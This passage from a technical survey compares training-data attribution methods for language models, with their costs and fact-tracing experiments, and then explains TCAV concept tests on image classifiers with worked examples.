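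$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\big).$$

If the models that do worse on $z$ also tend to do worse on the query, $z$ gets a positive score. Near a well-behaved minimum, the cloud of models is roughly Gaussian, and its covariance matrix is the inverse of the damped Hessian. If both losses are also nearly linear across the cloud, their covariance is that inverse multiplied by one loss's gradient on each side, which is the usual damped influence score up to a constant factor. The method also works for layers that EK-FAC can't handle, such as normalization layers.

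Every model in the cloud must process every training example and query, so scoring a million examples with 2,000 models would take two billion forward passes. Kreer and colleagues report that their method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models they timed, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. The test strongly favored sampling, because it scored only 400 training sequences, while EK-FAC first had to be fitted on a million. On a small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster and about as accurate. On the language model with 14 million parameters, sampling reached an LDS of only 0.11, half that of EK-FAC, even after a wide search for good settings. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Kreer and colleagues put the method's current limits at about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters, and list the choice of settings as an open problem.

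### Encoders that imitate the scores

An *encoder* is a small network that turns a text into a short list of numbers, its embedding. If the similarity between two embeddings predicts influence, scoring a training example takes one pass through the encoder and no gradients. AirRep and Influcoder both score examples this way, but they learn from different things.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained AirRep on the results of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples, then trained an encoder to predict which subsets gave a lower loss on each test example. On four datasets, AirRep's average LDS was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for LoGra, and it was about 80 times faster once trained. Part of its lead comes from weighting the members of a group by their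 relevance to the query, without which its LDS was 0.20. As with STRIDE, the LDS is a less independent test of AirRep because AirRep trains on nearly the same task.

The results of the comparison also depended heavily on the dataset. An ordinary text encoder with no training on influence matched LoGra at 0.27 on the dataset with safe and unsafe answers, but scored below 0.02 on the other three.

AirRep has to be trained first, so it takes less computation than LoGra only when that training is spread over many examples. Sun and colleagues calculated that this happens at about 475,000 examples, but they used a version of AirRep that needs less computation and was only about as accurate as a small LoGra.

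Influcoder learns to reproduce gradient similarity computed on LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that some fine-tuning methods train while freezing the rest of the model. It needs far less preparation than AirRep, and Kachler and colleagues found it 35 times faster than LoGra on a model with 4 billion parameters. However, it can inherit every error that comes from ignoring the Hessian, and its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of data it wasn't trained on.

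### Measured costs

The numbers below can be compared only within the same test. Li and colleagues' times leave out preprocessing, and Liu and colleagues scored only 512 training sequences, so EK-FAC takes seconds in one test and hours in another. "Leave-one-out" is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the results of replaying the same training run without one sequence.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Scoring time | Storage or memory |
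|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: GPT-2 small, one H200 | Gradient similarity | LDS 0.06 | 210 s | 575 GiB disk |
| Same | LoGra | LDS 0.31 | 211 s | 575 GiB disk |
| Same | LoRIF | LDS 0.34 | 287 s | 511 GiB disk |
| Same | EK-FAC | LDS 0.39 | 20 hours | 2 GiB disk |
| Li and colleagues: Olmo3-7B, one H200 | LoGra | Tail-patch 0.55% | 782 s | 1,639 GiB disk |
| Same | LoRIF | Tail-patch 0.99% | 470 s | 647 GiB disk |
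| Liu and colleagues: GPT-2, one B200 | EK-FAC | Leave-one-out 0.66 | 17 s | 30 GB GPU |
| Same | MAGIC | Leave-one-out 0.83 | 1,265 s | 24 GB GPU |
| Liu and colleagues: OLMo-3-7B, one B200 | EK-FAC | Leave-one-out 0.40 | 3,444 s | 139 GB GPU |
| Same | EK-FAC, compressed | Leave-one-out 0.30 | 126 s | 40 GB GPU |
| Kreer and colleagues: image classifier, 2 million parameters | Bayesian influence function | Similar to EK-FAC | 5 times EK-FAC | – |
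| Sun and colleagues: Qwen2.5-0.5B | LoGra | LDS 0.18 | 80 times AirRep | 18,432 numbers per example |
| Same | AirRep | LDS 0.26 | – | 384 numbers per example |
| Kachler and colleagues: Pythia-1B | Gradient similarity | Precision 0.63 | 1,373 s | – |
| Same | Influcoder | Precision 0.65 | 126 s, plus 247 s setup | – |

Compression reduced EK-FAC's accuracy by a quarter on the 7-billion-parameter model. On GPT-2, the compressed version scored 0.70, slightly higher than the uncompressed version.

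### What a research group can run

Two software libraries from 2026 make most of these methods available without custom engineering. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first public versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, a projection method built for pretraining data. Users can store gradients on disk for later queries, or process the training text once and keep only the scores. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, the library handled models of up to 72 billion parameters with gradient similarity and up to 14 billion with EK-FAC.

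Quirke and colleagues advise choosing, within the budget, the method that comes closest to full differentiation through training. Their own test on a fine-tuned GPT-2 supports this, with an LDS of 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. But MAGIC and SOURCE need saved states from the training run, which the developers of many open models don't release, so outsiders can usually apply these two methods only to their own fine-tuning.

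Memory is the other limit. In Liu and colleagues' tests, MAGIC ran out of memory on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, even on a processor with 183 GB. Training only LoRA adapters avoids this problem. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens of mostly biology-related text. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when random tokens were removed.

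The dattri-LLM library extends compressed EK-FAC to 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors. Liu and colleagues report that it runs on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, though some competitors ran without compression, so better engineering explains only part of the gap. Both libraries can also record gradients while a model trains, which avoids a second pass through the data. Quirke and colleagues estimate that recording gradients slows training by 17%. These gradients reflect the model at the time they were recorded rather than the finished model.

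### Full pretraining

Li and colleagues' largest run covered the fine-tuning data of Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples cut to at most 512 tokens each. Computing the gradients took 180 hours on two H200 processors. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take the same two processors more than ten years, and large models are now pretrained on many trillions. A company with thousands of processors could do it in days or weeks, but few research groups could. Storing the results would take about a petabyte per trillion tokens with LoGra, which uses half a mebibyte per example, and about 180 terabytes with LoRIF's smaller setting.

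TrackStar has come closest, with an index of up to 87 terabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. The index covered 160 billion tokens, about 30 times as many as most scans in the 52-billion-parameter study. Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning, so nobody yet knows whether a low-compute encoder can learn the influence of pretraining data. Training one the same way would require many pretraining runs, at least on small models, to measure the effects it learns from.

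## Whether top-ranked pretraining text contains the fact or rule in question

When a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", the top-ranked training text often doesn't say that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The scores may be wrong in such cases, or the model may have learned the answer partly from text that never states it. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues measured how often text stating the answer ranks at the top, using models they trained with and without that text.

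### Splitting the training text

Sindlinger and colleagues separated the sentences in a corpus that carry a given fact or grammatical pattern from the other sentences. They trained one model on the whole corpus and a second, starting from the same random parameters, on only the other sentences. They kept the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the missing sentences presumably made the difference. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each item were among those removed.

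The models were versions of GPT-2. Those trained on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens had 125 million parameters, and those trained on 5.6 billion tokens had 356 million. The text came from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed writing. For facts, the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They studied four grammatical patterns:

- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
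- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".
- Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items, words that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".

A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one.

The facts came from BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The model chooses among 5 to 60 candidate answers, and a fact counts as learned only if the model picks the right answer for all three phrasings of the question. Sindlinger and colleagues used the facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. For each of these facts that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities.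 They also removed sentences naming only one of them, unless that entity appeared at least 30,000 times.

The two sentences in a grammatical pair share most of their words, and so does a fact paired with a wrong answer. To cancel the influence of the shared words, the researchers ranked each training sentence $z$ by its influence on the correct sentence $s^+$ minus its influence on the incorrect one $s^-$:

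$$I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-).$$

Someone explaining an ordinary output has no incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, wh-islands and "there", but recovered much less for reflexives and negative polarity items.

They compared three approximations: gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final correction of the curvatures. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that never consults the model. With common settings, BM25 scores a text by

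$$\sum_{w}\mathrm{idf}(w)\,\frac{2.5\,f_w}{f_w+1.5\,(0.25+0.75\,\ell)},$$

where the sum runs over the words of the query, $f_w$ is how often word $w$ occurs in the text, $\ell$ is the text's length relative to the average, and $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. In a text of average length, the first occurrence of a word counts 1 and the second adds 0.43. No amount of repetition can raise the total above 2.5, so a text can't win just by repeating one word.

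### How often the scores found the removed text

The table gives the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the share of the top ten sentences that came from the removed part.

| Pattern | Accuracy with / without the text | Items used | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 98.1% / 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
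| Negative polarity items | 86.0% / 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% / 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% / 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best rate was 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. This is low for someone trying to find a fact's source, but far better than chance. The researchers removed about 891,000 sentences from Common Corpus for 113 facts, roughly 8,000 per fact, and searched among more than 5 million, so picking sentences at random would succeed far less than 1% of the time.

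K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity was usually weakest, but on wh-islands it found more than twice as much of the removed text as TrackStar. K-FAC therefore looks like the safest choice of the three, although the researchers trained only one model per condition.

BM25 trivially found the removed text for reflexives 100% of the time, because the researchers had identified reflexive sentences by searching for words such as "himself", and subtracting the incorrect sentence leaves BM25 with little else to search for. BM25 matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse than the best influence method everywhere else, including on facts. But the subtraction hurts BM25 on facts because it cancels the first entity and leaves only the answer. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence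 alone.

The grammar results also depend on the filters. In a hand check of 100 sentences, the filter for "there" caught 78% of the real cases. Many cases therefore remained in the reduced corpus, which may be why accuracy barely fell. The wh-island filter caught 62%, and 38% of the sentences it flagged did not have the pattern. Between 79% and 99% of K-FAC's successful finds, depending on the pattern, contained the same key word as the test sentence. If a sentence with "himself" ranks highly for another sentence with "himself", that is weak evidence that the scores track the rule for reflexives rather than the word.

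### What else ranked highly

Many of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has a pronoun that agrees with the subject, as a reflexive must, and a sentence with a plain negation has the negation in "not anymore" but lacks "anymore".

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named both entities and 66% named only one. About 22% were fragments with no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these also named a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to having scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. A smaller share stated the same relation for another entity, such as the capital of Germany, or used the words "capital of" with no relevant entity.

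Sentences like these could still affect the answer. A model that has often read "Paris" is more likely to produce "Paris" when asked for a capital, even if it hasn't learned which country Paris belongs to. The removal results also suggest that models don't learn facts only from text that joins the two entities. The full Wikipedia model knew 659 of the facts, and the reduced model still knew 398 of them. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) rewrote documents in which a fact's two entities appeared together and then repeated that stretch of pretraining, but this only partly suppressed learning of the facts.

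The reduced model lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain the gains by the removal of competing answers. Without "Warsaw" in the corpus, for example, the model can choose "Prague" for the Czech Republic. But the two models were also trained on their text in different orders, so ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of the gains and losses. If so, removing the sentences did not cause the loss of some of the 261 facts, and the low recovery rate is partly a result of how the researchers chose the test items.

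### Text that states a fact and text that raises its probability

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured separately whether text states a fact and whether it makes the model more likely to give the answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages, and searched the whole corpus for each of 5,415 facts.

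Their method, TrackStar, starts from the gradient of the loss $L$ on a text $z$ and computes

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}.$$

$V$ is the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the training algorithm already tracks. The division is entry by entry. As in TRAK, a random matrix $P$ compresses the result, in this case to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ takes the place of the Hessian. Chang and colleagues estimated $R$ mostly from the queries' own gradients, which reduces the weight of directions common to all queries, such as those produced by the wording "is located in the following country". The score is the cosine of the angle between $G$ for the passage and $G$ for the query, so a passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

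To judge whether a passage states a fact, they used a language model trained to recognize when one text implies another. They checked 200 of its verdicts by hand. Of the 100 passages it had marked as stating the fact, 13 did not, and of the 100 it had not marked, 11 did. They measured each top-ranked passage's effect on the model with the tail-patch test, which takes one extra training step on that passage.

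| Ranking method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, a text encoder | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| TrackStar without $R$ | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar without $R$ or equal lengths | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much. In a smaller search over Wikipedia sentences, those labeled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. Li and colleagues found a similar result with a method that compares a model's activations instead of gradients. A language model rated the method's choices more relevant than LoGra's, but they had much less effect in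 the tail-patch test.

The tail-patch test favors gradient methods, because the effect of one more training step is close to what they estimate. It can also miss the source of a fact. If the model has already learned that Munich is in Germany, training on another sentence that states this will hardly change the model, even if it learned the fact from similar sentences. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason TrackStar found fewer fact-stating passages for the most common facts.

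Across all queries, 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Some passages that didn't state the fact still supported the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Others look like errors, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. TrackStar found more fact-stating text as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between the text it ranks highest and the text that states the fact may be smaller in larger models.

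### Factual and reasoning questions

The text we would expect to rank highly depends on the task. A model can get a fact from a sentence that states it, but it can solve an arithmetic problem without having seen the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, and searched the top 500 documents for the answer.

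Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top-ranked text for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which explains part of the difference between the models. The factual questions were also chosen so that each model got half of them wrong, and there is little reason to expect a document with the right answer to support a wrong one. The 55% and 30% are therefore poor estimates of how often the top-ranked text includes the source of a correct answer.

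Ruis and colleagues found documents containing steps of the solution for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents ranked below the top 500, so answers missing from the sample can't alone explain the reasoning result. The documents that ranked highly often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 included code or mathematics for computing a slope in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on slope questions with different numbers. This mostly did not hold for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, though some of the correlation seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

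Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from such documents instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledge that their sample covers only part of the training data and could have missed rare documents with a large effect. That seems unlikely for sums with small numbers, which must be common in the training data. A bigger gap is that they never retrained on pretraining data without the top-ranked documents. They did run this check on fine-tuning data for a reading-comprehension task. When they removed the 2,000 highest-ranked of 8,000 examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model again, accuracy was 38%, compared with 43% when they chose the examples to remove by gradient similarity and 57% when they chose them at random.

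### Removing influential text that lacks the rule

Influence scores can therefore be right even when the top-ranked text does not state the fact, because other text may have had more effect on the model. But this explanation could be used to defend any ranking unless researchers test it. They can do so by removing the high-scoring text that does not contain the fact or rule, retraining the model, and comparing it with a model retrained after removing the same amount of other text. If the scores are right, removing the high-scoring text should reduce performance on the task more.

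Dai, Zhou and colleagues did this for grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. Their output $f$ was the average of $\log\sigma(m)$ over pairs of sentences, where $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. This gives most weight to pairs where $m$ is small or negative. They ranked all the training sentences with EK-FAC, set aside every sentence their filters flagged as containing the phenomenon, and removed the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models from the same initial parameters, with the remaining sentences in the same order, which removes much of the usual noise.

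Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

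A typical sentence in the removed group is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It ranked highly for a phenomenon in which a reflexive must agree with a subject that contains a relative clause, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves." The ESPN sentence has a reflexive and its subject, but no relative clause. Such partial matches were common. The removed sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

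This is the best evidence so far that influence scores can be right about text that doesn't contain the rule, but the filters are narrow in places. One counts "those products" as lacking determiner-noun agreement because "products" is not on its list of nouns. The largest losses also tended to come from phenomena the models had barely learned, where removing sentences may just shift a weak preference tied to the test sentences' templates.

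For the five phenomena with enough examples, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that contain the phenomenon. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences that lack it. But this doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more, because they chose the 60,000 sentences at random from a larger set, and so compared average text that contains the phenomenon with the most influential text that lacks it.

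### Facts with a known source

If researchers invent a fact and put it only in a known set of documents, a model can't have learned it from anything else in the training data, so failure to retrieve those documents is evidence against the scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and measured what share of each fact's documents ranked at the top.

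With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK fell to under 10% and EK-FAC to 45%. The other gradient methods stayed below 35% throughout. BM25 did well because each function had a unique name. Some of the decline with repetition may be legitimate, since removing one of 50 documents that teach the same thing changes little. But unrelated documents often ranked higher, even though removing them should change even less.

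Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is related to that of the log-odds by

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

When the model has learned to predict the crucial token with $p=0.99$, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that token's gradient a hundredfold, and the many less certain tokens in the document outweigh it. Replacing the loss with the log-odds removes this factor. Yu and colleagues tested gradient similarity with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents that copied the query's wording. It found 1% of the right documents with the usual loss, 35% with the log-odds, 30% with the usual loss but only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens counted, and 100% with both changes.

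Without the factor $1-p$, the score no longer estimates the effect of giving a document slightly more weight. That factor is the gap between label and prediction, which Geertsema and Geertsema identified as one part of influence. Even so, the revised score did better in a retraining test on another set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the original score and by 40% with the log-odds. For EK-FAC, the drop rose from 30% to 46% with both changes. The original scores had therefore missed text that the models depended on.

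The decisive experiment for facts learned in pretraining would be to remove the high-scoring text that does not state a fact and then repeat the pretraining. Sindlinger, Chang, Ruis and their colleagues did not do this, and the experiment is still missing. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes changes to Persian training text that would suit such a test. One deletes every sentence that names the subject of a fact, and another replaces those sentences with neutral ones that keep the name. A control deletes random sentences that name neither the subject nor the answer. Comparing the deletion with the replacement would help show how much the model's answer depends on familiarity with the name alone.

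## Testing image classifiers for human concepts

An influence analysis returns a ranked list of training examples, and a person must then work out what the top ones have in common. In *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), the person names a concept first, then tests whether the network's output is sensitive to it. Kim and colleagues tried the method mainly on GoogLeNet and Inception v3, two widely used networks that recognize things such as zebras and fire engines.

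### From example pictures to a score

Testing whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" takes six steps:

1. Collect striped pictures and random pictures.
2. Record one layer's activations for both sets. In a convolutional network these form a grid with several numbers at each position, so flatten the grid into one long list.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
4. Take the perpendicular to its boundary as the CAV, $v$, and scale it to length 1.
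5. For each zebra photograph, compute the directional derivative of the zebra logit along $v$, which Kim and colleagues call the photograph's *conceptual sensitivity*.
6. Find the TCAV score, the share of these sensitivities that are positive.

The striped pictures don't have to come from the network's training data. Each layer has its own CAV and its own score.

Take a layer with only two neurons. Suppose the activations of the striped pictures average (5, 4) and those of the random pictures average (1, 1), and the classifier's boundary runs midway between the two averages, at right angles to the line that joins them. That line has direction (4, 3) and length 5, so the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra photographs then give these sensitivities:

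| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| B | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| C | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| D | (−1, 2) | −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 |

Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive, not on its size. If photograph B had a sensitivity of −5, the score would still be 0.75, although the average sensitivity would be negative. But if B's sensitivity moved from −0.01 to 0.01, the score would rise from 0.75 to 1.

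Kim and colleagues mention that another measure could take the size of the sensitivities into account. *Concept-based Interpretability* defines one in the documentation for Captum, a software library that includes TCAV. It divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. Here that gives 3.4/3.6, or 0.94.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half. Here $S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. With $\alpha=1$, the four photographs count as 0.79, 0.42, 0.99 and 0.66, and the score is 0.71.

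Schnoor and colleagues read an ordinary score near 1 as mostly positive influence, near 0 as mostly negative influence, and near 0.5 as neutral. But a score of 0.5 can also arise when the concept strongly raises the logit for half the photographs and strongly lowers it for the other half.

In the last layers of many networks, a single CAV can only give a score of 0 or 1. Suppose the zebra logit in the two-neuron case is $2a_1-a_2+1$. Its gradient is (2, −1) for every photograph, so every sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 and the score is 1. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score is always 0 or 1 when the rest of the network is linear, as it is after the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet. A score of 1 at such a layer shows only that the CAV and the class's weights have a positive dot product, not that the concept matters more than one with a score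 of 0.8 in an earlier layer.

### Testing against random pictures

A layer can have 100,000 activations or more, which gives a linear classifier enough dimensions to separate almost any two small sets of pictures, even random ones. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues keep the same concept pictures and train a new CAV against a fresh set of random pictures, typically 500 times. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

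The reason for 0.5 is symmetry. If we swap two random sets, the CAV reverses direction, every positive sensitivity becomes negative, and a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. Over many pairs of random sets, the scores should therefore average about 0.5. With $R$ runs, an average score of $\bar s$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar s-0.5}{\sigma/\sqrt{R}}.$$

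Kim and colleagues also halve the threshold for significance, to correct for testing two hypotheses.

With 500 runs, even a very small difference from 0.5 can pass the test. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $t$ is about 3.4, which is clearly significant. But such a concept raises the logit for barely more photographs than it lowers it for. A concept can therefore pass without being important, because passing means only that the direction of the effect is consistent across runs.

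The concept pictures are also the same in every run, so anything else they have in common, such as a background, can make the scores consistent. Even a fixed set of random pictures may share a chance feature that pulls every CAV in the same direction. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial on zebras and stripes, helps with this by comparing the scores of the striped pictures with those of one fixed random set tested against other random sets. In GoogLeNet, with 120 pictures per concept and 50 zebra photographs, "striped" scored 0.98 or 1 against each of two random sets in all three layers tested. The scores of the random sets overlapped with one another.

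The t-test also assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied TCAV to a network that detects seizures in recordings of brain activity, using up to 40 examples per concept and 50 random sets. They found that their scores were clearly not normally distributed, so they switched to a test that compares only the ranks of the scores.

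In a last layer, each run scores either 0 or 1, so the average score is the share of runs that scored 1. When Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" on an Inception v3 network that recognizes hair color, 30 runs at one late layer averaged 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen of 0 would produce those numbers, so the average looks like a moderate effect even though no single run had a moderate score.

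### Comparing related concepts

Striped and dotted pictures both have strong textures, so their CAVs can point in similar directions, and each concept may score high partly because of what it shares with the other. To separate them, Kim and colleagues use a *relative CAV*, for which the classifier is trained to tell one concept's pictures from the other's instead of from random pictures. With three concepts, the negative set for "striped" contains both the dotted and the meshed pictures. Many of their results, including those for zebras, use relative CAVs.

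Suppose the activations for dotted pictures in the two-neuron layer average (6, 1). Their CAV against the random pictures is (1, 0), and the sensitivities along it for the four zebra photographs are 1, 0.5, 2 and −1. Three of the four are positive, so "dotted" scores 0.75, the same as "striped". The relative CAV points from the dotted average to the striped one, in the direction (−1, 3). The derivative along it is positive only for photographs C and D, so the relative score is 0.5. The scores against random pictures were equal partly because the first neuron responds to both textures.

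In their review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) recommend relative scores for finding which of several concepts is most relevant, but not for deciding whether a concept is relevant. For example, "striped" could score 1 against "dotted" because stripes raise the zebra logit, or only because dots lower it.

### Stripes, gender and race

In GoogLeNet and Inception v3, Kim and colleagues found the associations most people would expect: red for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. "Dotted" also scored high for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet, but it failed the significance test. "Striped" was the most important texture in every layer where the CAVs passed the test.

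These results are reassuring, but they depend on people's expectations of what the networks use. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on GoogLeNet with ladybugs. "Polka dotted" scored high, as expected, but so did "striped", especially in later layers. They suggest that the "striped" score comes from blades of grass, which appear in many ladybug photographs. If so, the score reflects something the network uses, but it would mislead anyone who thought it described the insect.

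Neither network had labels for gender or race, but both concepts affected their outputs. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was strongly associated with ping-pong balls. Stock and Cisse had already noticed the ping-pong association by looking at examples, and TCAV quantified it. The effect of race on "ping-pong ball" grew in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

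A likely explanation is that photographs of ping-pong balls often show players, and the network learned to use the players as evidence. Kim and colleagues did not check this by changing the people in the photographs. The scores also can't show how often the association leads to a wrong classification, because they reflect only the direction of a small change.

The test for the class "dumbbell" used just 30 pictures of each concept, collected from an image search engine. "Arms" scored as more important than the other concepts. This agrees with earlier work at Google, in which a picture generated to show what a network had learned to recognize as a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

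Kim and colleagues also checked whether the CAVs represent the intended concepts by sorting pictures according to how closely their activations line up with a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEO pictures showed people in suits. The same check can expose badly chosen examples. If a CAV for "CEO" mostly detects suits, it is a poor test of anything else about CEOs.

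The accuracy of the linear classifiers roughly shows where in the network each concept becomes available. On held-out pictures, classifiers for colors were accurate in every layer, while those for objects and people became more accurate in higher layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar order when they tracked textures through the training of a ResNet-50, whose early and middle layers were more likely to learn textures than its late ones.

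In an appendix, Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on *adversarial examples*, pictures with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. They altered a picture of random noise and a photograph of something else until the network classified each as a zebra with at least 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these pictures were distributed differently from those for real zebras, so unusual scores might help flag an attack. They tested only one simple kind of attack, and it was not designed to evade detection by TCAV.

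### Captions with a known answer

The best evidence in the paper comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues could estimate what the networks used to classify images. They captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers by writing the class name at the bottom of each. They then trained four networks, each on a version of the dataset with a different share of the captions, from none to all, replaced by random words such as "rabbit".

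A network could learn to recognize a cab from the picture, from the word "cab", or from both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without captions. Accuracy would stay high if a network had learned to use the picture, but fall if it had depended on the caption. Kim and colleagues also made one CAV from the pictures of a class and another from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

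For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy on images without captions, even the network trained with captions that were always correct, and the TCAV score for the picture was also high. For cucumbers, accuracy and the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable. The scores therefore matched what the networks had learned. But the test covered only four networks, and a caption and a photograph are about as easy to tell apart as two concepts can be.

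Kim and colleagues then tested whether *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, give people the same information. They recruited 50 people online and showed each person maps from one of two networks, one trained with no random captions and the other with only random captions. In each of six tasks, participants saw four photographs with their maps and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

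People could tell from the saliency maps which concept was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment tested two kinds of map, and whenever one kind showed the right answer, the other did not.

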